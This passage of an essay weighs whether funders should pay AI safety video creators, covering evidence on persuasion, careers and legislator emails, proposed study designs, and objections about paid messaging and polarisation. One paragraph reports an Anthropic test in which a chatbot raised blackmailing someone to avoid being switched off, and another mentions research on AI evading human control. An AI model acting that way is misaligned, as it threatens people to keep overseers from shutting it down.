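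These people had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their initial estimates were far above the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study. It is harder to attribute the difference between newcomers and experts to a wish to please the speaker, but the groups were tiny. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found no clear effect when AI experts read passages on AI safety, though the experts generally liked the passages.

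Noah Wilson's pilot of a three-minute written explainer produced a much larger number, with 79 percent of readers saying afterwards that they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. But people who have just read a warning often say it worried them, so such self-reports are weaker evidence than a change in their answers.

We can be fairly confident that people hearing the case for the first time become somewhat more worried by the end of the survey. We know very little about whether they are still worried a month later.

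### Careers

While preparing the cost-effectiveness estimate, Abramovitch spent three days asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them mentioned Rob Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, according to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*.

Four of the 50 were acquaintances in the field whom Abramovitch messaged. The other 46 or so were at Mox or at Taco Tuesday, another San Francisco gathering, where Abramovitch approached anyone who seemed friendly enough. People there are already unusually likely to care about AI safety. Anyone who watched Miles for years and then went into other work probably wasn't there to be asked, so the poll cannot show what share of viewers change careers. It also cannot show what share of AI safety workers came through video, because Abramovitch did not limit it to people who work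 in the field. The question was about YouTubers, so nobody could answer with a book, a course or a friend.

Trazzi also objected that for about eight years Miles was practically the only person making talking-head videos about AI safety, so his name would come up first even if his influence were modest. That seems right, but it doesn't account for the three people who credited him with their careers.

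If the videos changed only those three careers, the LTFF's roughly $303,000 works out to about $101,000 per career. The true figure is probably lower, because in three days Abramovitch is very unlikely to have met everyone whose career they changed. But if the videos only brought those three people into the field a year sooner, the same money bought three extra years of work at about $101,000 a year, which is not cheap.

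Other creators have similar stories. Trazzi has met quite a few people, some from programmes like MATS, who discovered AI safety through his podcast. Spartz wrote that a large chunk of people in the field cite Miles as their entry point, but gave no survey to support this, and neither Abramovitch nor Trazzi offered one in reply. These stories show that videos sometimes lead to careers, but funders can't use them to estimate what share of an audience will enter the field.

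80,000 Hours should be better able to track whether viewers change, since it runs both the AI in Context channel and a careers service. In its own evaluation, it counted about 197,000 new subscribers from the *AI 2027* video and 50,000 from the MechaHitler video, but it had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what they should do. Some viewers already knew 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the *AI 2027* video in a newsletter to 500,000 people.

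A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, said that animal advocates have made many documentaries and that some funders want more because of personal experience or intuition. The commenter knew of no clear evidence that these films were a cost-effective way to help animals.

### Emails to legislators

Actions people take online within minutes of watching are much easier to count. In May 2025 Siliconversations, then a little-known YouTube channel, released a video on how to email a representative about AI risk in 17 seconds with a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. According to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, the video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per hundred views.

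Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI. It got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video. He gave no number, but even 2,000 emails would be one per 700 views, compared with one per 40 for Siliconversations.

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations talked relentlessly about sending emails and made that the whole point of the video, whereas other videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link underneath. This is plausible, but the two channels also had different audiences, and Siliconversations' viewers may have been more willing to write. One person can also send several emails, and some people would have written without the video. The count also doesn't show whether any legislator read the emails or changed a vote.

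A video's subject may matter as well as what it asks viewers to do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. Yet the Siliconversations video that got viewers to send emails had a title about AI killing the viewer. These results could both hold if a message that fails to move most people works well on a small audience that already takes it seriously. The test also measured survey responses, which may be poor predictors of who will send an email.

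Trazzi's formula multiplies views by successful calls to action per view, so views cancel out, leaving the number of successful actions before the quality scores are applied. By that measure, Siliconversations ranks above Rational Animations, despite having about an eighteenth of the views.

The formula undervalues careers even if a funder waits long enough to count career changes. Suppose one video prompts viewers to send 2,000 emails to Congress, and another leads five viewers to become alignment researchers three years later. The formula would score the first video at 2,000 and the second at five, because it has no term for how many emails a career is worth. The funder would have to decide that separately.

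Counting clicks also makes it hard to divide credit among the things a person has read, watched or heard. Abramovitch thought people often need one to three years of engagement with EA material before making a big career change. Trazzi's understanding of *AI 2027* came from a podcast, then the original text, then two videos, and finally from cutting clips of interviews with one of its authors. If he had clicked a link under one of those clips, that clip would have received all the credit.

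### What a better test would look like

The cheapest way to improve the evidence is to give each video its own tracked link. ControlAI could then report how many emails came through each creator's link, and 80,000 Hours could report how many people applied for career advice and how many it accepted. Trazzi has already suggested that both organisations share figures on the traffic they get from videos. The counts would leave out people who close the video and search for the organisation a month later, and would include people who would have applied anyway. A funder could still use them to fairly compare two creators who make the same request to similar audiences.

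To find out what would have happened without a video, a funder has to keep it from some people for a while. That is hard with a public YouTube video, but a funder could randomise the paid promotion. It might choose 60 American cities, promote the video in 30 of them at random, and wait three months before promoting it in the rest. ControlAI's tool presumably uses senders' locations to find their representatives, so it should be possible to compare emails from the two groups of cities. The result would apply to people who saw the video as an advertisement, who are probably less interested than those who chose to watch it.

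Measuring whether videos change viewers' opinions requires a randomised study with follow-up surveys. A researcher could recruit 2,000 people, show half of them a video on AI risk and the other half an unrelated video of the same length, and survey everyone again after one month and six months. The later surveys should cover many topics so that participants don't guess the study's purpose. They could also include a real petition to record signatures as well as opinions, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

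If about a third of the control group named AI as an extinction risk, a study of this size would reliably detect a difference of around six percentage points, so it would be very unlikely to miss a lasting effect of 22 points. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a session averaging 38 minutes. At that rate, the first session would cost $33,000 before follow-ups and fees, about a fifth of the cost of the *AI 2027* video. If the effect had disappeared after a month, a funder would have little reason to pay for general awareness unless viewers kept coming back.

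Even 2,000 people are too few to measure career changes. If one viewer in 10,000 eventually joins the field, a group of 1,000 viewers will most likely include nobody who does. It would make more sense for MATS, the AI safety course provider BlueDot and 80,000 Hours to ask applicants what first interested them in AI safety, what they watched, read or listened to before applying, and what they think they would be doing otherwise. People are not very good at answering that last question, but asking every applicant would at least replace Habryka's 15 percent guess with a count.

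## What are the reasons not to fund them?

Even if a video brings hundreds of people into AI safety, as its funder hoped, the field may be worse off for having them.

### Growing the field, and perhaps AI too

In the 2020 Long-Term Future Fund report on Miles's second grant, Habryka put at least a 5 percent chance on the field's growth being harmful. He worried that the field might become harder to coordinate, that bad ideas might catch on, or that too many people might join without the background or talent to contribute much.

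A 5 percent chance of harm matters more the larger the harm would be. If growth would do as much harm in the bad case as it does good in the other, the risk lowers the grant's expected value by only a tenth. To cancel the expected value, the harm would have to be 19 times as large as the good, or four times as large if the chance of harm were 20 percent. Habryka didn't estimate the size of the harm, so a more pessimistic funder could accept his reasoning and still turn the grant down.

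His safeguard was trusting Miles to change course if outreach began to do more harm than good. It is reasonable to trust one person in this way after following their work for years, but that doesn't justify the same trust in a whole programme of creators. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects, and most of the dozen or so people in the Frame Fellowship were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

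Bad ideas also spread more easily when frightening videos get more views. One of Spartz's videos described a test by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it got 10 million views. He had found the murder detail deep in Anthropic's paper, so the title wasn't invented. But a creator who sees a result like that will look for the most frightening detail in the next paper too.

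Habryka seems to want at least some kinds of growth. In 2026 he started Lightcone Commons, a platform that was expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, mostly to AI safety work. But picking projects to fund is far more selective than recruiting from YouTube, so this is weak evidence of what he now thinks of outreach.

The field's needs have changed as well. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, covering much of the LTFF's former scope, it argued that the field had plenty of fellowships and courses to train people but too few organisations to employ them. If that is right, another thousand keen viewers will mostly increase competition for the same jobs. That would be more wasteful than harmful, but it weakens the field-building case on which the LTFF first funded Miles.

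Publicity might also speed up AI development by attracting investment. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) gives some support for this. It reported that talk of extinction, if anything, counts in the companies' favour, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. But the analysts it interviewed cared mainly about revenue. Investors already had plenty of reasons to notice AI by then, so one more explainer was unlikely to attract much more investment.

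A more serious concern is that outreach may supply AI companies with staff. A decade of grants aimed at elite institutions led people into jobs in government, universities and think tanks, but also at AI labs. Some of those at the labs do safety work, and some leave and warn about the risks. A communicator can point viewers towards safety courses, but has no say over where they work five years later. The replies to the growth objection are weakest on this point.

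### Does paying for a message spoil it?

Critics of AI safety also complain that rich donors have bought the public's concern. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, called public distrust of AI manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, who by her count had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

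That total covers far more than persuasion. Until recently the donors mostly funded work aimed at elite institutions, so social video is a change of strategy. The Future of Life Institute's accelerator planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators, or $1.2 million a year. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that AI companies have paid influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products. Two deals of that size would equal the accelerator's planned spending for a year.

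If the aim was to make people afraid of extinction, the funding also worked badly. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. This finding weakens Sacks's argument, but it also gives grantmakers little reason to fund more of the same work.

Other critics suspect that the AI companies are behind the warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026) responds by citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry, but money could still influence which worries get attention and which companies escape criticism. Dustin Moskovitz and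 Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest AI safety donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

How a viewer should judge the money depends on what it paid for. A grant to an independent channel supports the creator's work for a while, and the creator decides what to say. A sponsor pays to put a particular message in front of somebody else's audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. One channel can take both kinds of money. In an appeal on Manifund, Petr Lebedev of the channel SciencePetr listed $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses. The Frame Fellowship fell between the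 two because it required fellows to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

Disclosure tells viewers when to be sceptical, but many pro-industry campaigns have lacked it. In November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Few of the posts mentioned payment. Dowdell identified at least two dozen campaigns from tracking links that ran through an influencer marketing company, and only three of the promoted articles took a cautionary view of AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that takes a side in this dispute, but it has published its data, and the tracking links are fairly convincing evidence.

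Disclosing a sponsor doesn't guarantee trust, though. ControlAI openly sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science channel whose best-known presenter is Hank Green. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a post on the blog fromjason.xyz, still objected that "The video itself is the advertisement." The blogger also complained of not being able to tell who funds ControlAI, which naming ControlAI as the sponsor doesn't resolve.

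Green later said he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us, although he takes the opposite view seriously. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel, without a sponsor. The funder evidently didn't buy his opinion, but it did pay for a warning from a presenter who half doubts it. Funders avoid this problem when they support people who already hold the views they express. But even those people will know what the funder believes when they apply for a second grant, so they may censor themselves even if editorial independence stops the funder from rewriting the script.

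Funders also worry that visible money will turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to opposing camps had polarised the field. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, also published by Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) traced much of the hostility to accounts tied to the AI industry and the White House, but conceded that AI safety has many well-funded groups trying to reach the public and that they deserve scepticism too.

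In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the journalist who posts as garrison replied that once an issue is popular, partisan support helps the politician and doesn't harm the issue. The examples given, Trump's retreat on tariffs and Biden's trouble over the border, show politicians giving way on unpopular policies. That is encouraging, but neither case involved donors paying the messengers.

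Turning down YouTubers probably wouldn't have prevented the backlash. It surged in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, and many people called that fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Critics will suspect a motive whether or not anyone has paid for the message, but a funder can still avoid giving them secret funding to expose.

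### Legal and reputational risk

Some grants take up a lot of a funder's time or put its reputation at risk. The LTFF's departing head gave this as one reason for leaving in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026). A meaningful share of the grants the head had been most excited about were legally complex, such as grants to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Others risked harming the reputation of effective altruism and of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the head had begun to limit which ones to consider.

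The statement doesn't mention communicators, and most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble. But some communicators share the features the statement describes. Miles received his grants as an individual, and using a video to ask viewers to email their legislators is close to advocacy. Asking them to support a particular bill may count as lobbying, which US law allows charities to do only within limits.

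This is more a reason to choose the right funder than a reason not to fund the work at all. The departing head called the charity's caution reasonable and said leaving was a matter of preference. Such grants are still within the scope of the Transformative AI Fund, which is working on smoother procedures, and Lightcone Commons also accepts individuals, companies and advocacy groups. The legal work is a bigger burden for small grants, though, because checking a $10,000 grant can take as long as checking a $100,000 one.

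Reputational risk is harder to contain, because the funder can't control the audience. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehane had an obvious interest in making that accusation, and reading a book is weak evidence of what caused a crime. But if a grantee had made the last video such a person watched, the funder's reputation would suffer whatever the evidence.

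### Would the channel have managed without the grant?

A successful channel may not need a donor. The Cognitive Revolution covered about two-thirds of its estimated costs with its own revenue. If a show like that would continue without a grant, the money would mainly make its owners better off. A hit video may not need a donor either. Spartz's 10-million-view video would bring in $40,000 to $70,000 at the $4 to $7 per thousand views he has earned on YouTube.

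At those rates, a typical Miles video with 100,000 to 200,000 views would earn between $400 and $1,400. That is too little to live on for someone who spends weeks checking each script with researchers. Advertising pays by the number of viewers, but a field-building funder may care much more about who they are, so a grant is most likely to make a difference when it supports careful work for a small technical audience.

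Lebedev similarly argues that chasing reach would dilute the seriousness that made his channel, SciencePetr, worth funding, and that the incentives push him to do so unless someone pays him to resist them. He also says that if his plans fail, the channel will stay respected but small. A donor would therefore be paying for growth and quality in an existing channel, and would have to ask how much of that BlueDot's $120,000 has already paid for.

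The first grant is easier to defend. EA Funds argues that $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and a new channel has no advertising income to fall back on. Even then, a donor may change less than it appears. If the Future of Life Institute would otherwise have funded the channel, the grant frees up the institute's money for its next choice.

### What else the money could do

Any grant to a communicator is money that a researcher or campaigner doesn't get. So far these grants have been small. The LTFF gave out just under $35 million in its lifetime, and less than 1 percent of it went to Miles. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety research group, runs on a $36 million grant. That grant would cover the Future of Life Institute's accelerator for 30 years.

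If a communicator could have done good research instead, losing that research may matter more than the grant money. Jeffrey Ladish weighed this and chose communication. He left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research to study how AI systems can evade human control, but a couple of years later he decided that such research was plentiful and that the field lacked people to explain it. He was speaking to a room full of creators, and his view may not hold for other kinds of research, but he had done both jobs.

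Campaigners have also asked for much larger sums. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that ControlAI would need about $50 million a year for a concrete chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence within a few years. Some of that would go towards informing the public, and ControlAI already hires YouTubers, so a donor who gives to it instead may still pay for videos.

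*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026) calls grassroots advocacy, including communications advocacy, arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety given its urgency and potential. Vael Gates founded a grassroots group, and most of the organisations listed wrote their own descriptions, which nobody had independently verified. The claim also rests on a judgement about potential, without comparing results per dollar. It gives a donor some reason to consider grassroots groups and the communicators who work with them, but much less reason to consider a channel that explains alignment without asking viewers to do anything.

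Events have since weakened the case for only raising awareness. Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by late September, and polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in a week than in the previous year, as Johnston reports. No grant to a YouTuber has come close to matching this. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He argues that the remaining problem is that they don't yet consider it extremely important.

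Another video announcing that AI could be dangerous is probably worth less now that the news reaches more people than any channel, at no cost to funders. A funder could take this as a reason to stop funding channels altogether. But millions of newly worried people will want to know whether the worry is justified and what they can do, and news stories seldom tell them. Good explainers may be worth more to that audience than they were when few people were asking.

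A dollar given to a YouTuber this winter may cost grassroots groups more than the same dollar would in two years, when philanthropy could have much more money. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, with much of the early spending going towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. At that scale, a few hundred thousand dollars for video would displace very little. But most of that money hasn't arrived, and Gates wants grassroots groups to have more funding within weeks.

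The wave of funding may also never come. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, but in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asked how likely the leading labs were to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had given one person he consulted an estimate of 10 percent, and that person would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so the main donors could all have to cut back at once. Communicators who depend on grants would then lose their income at the same time, while those with sponsors or paying audiences might keep going.
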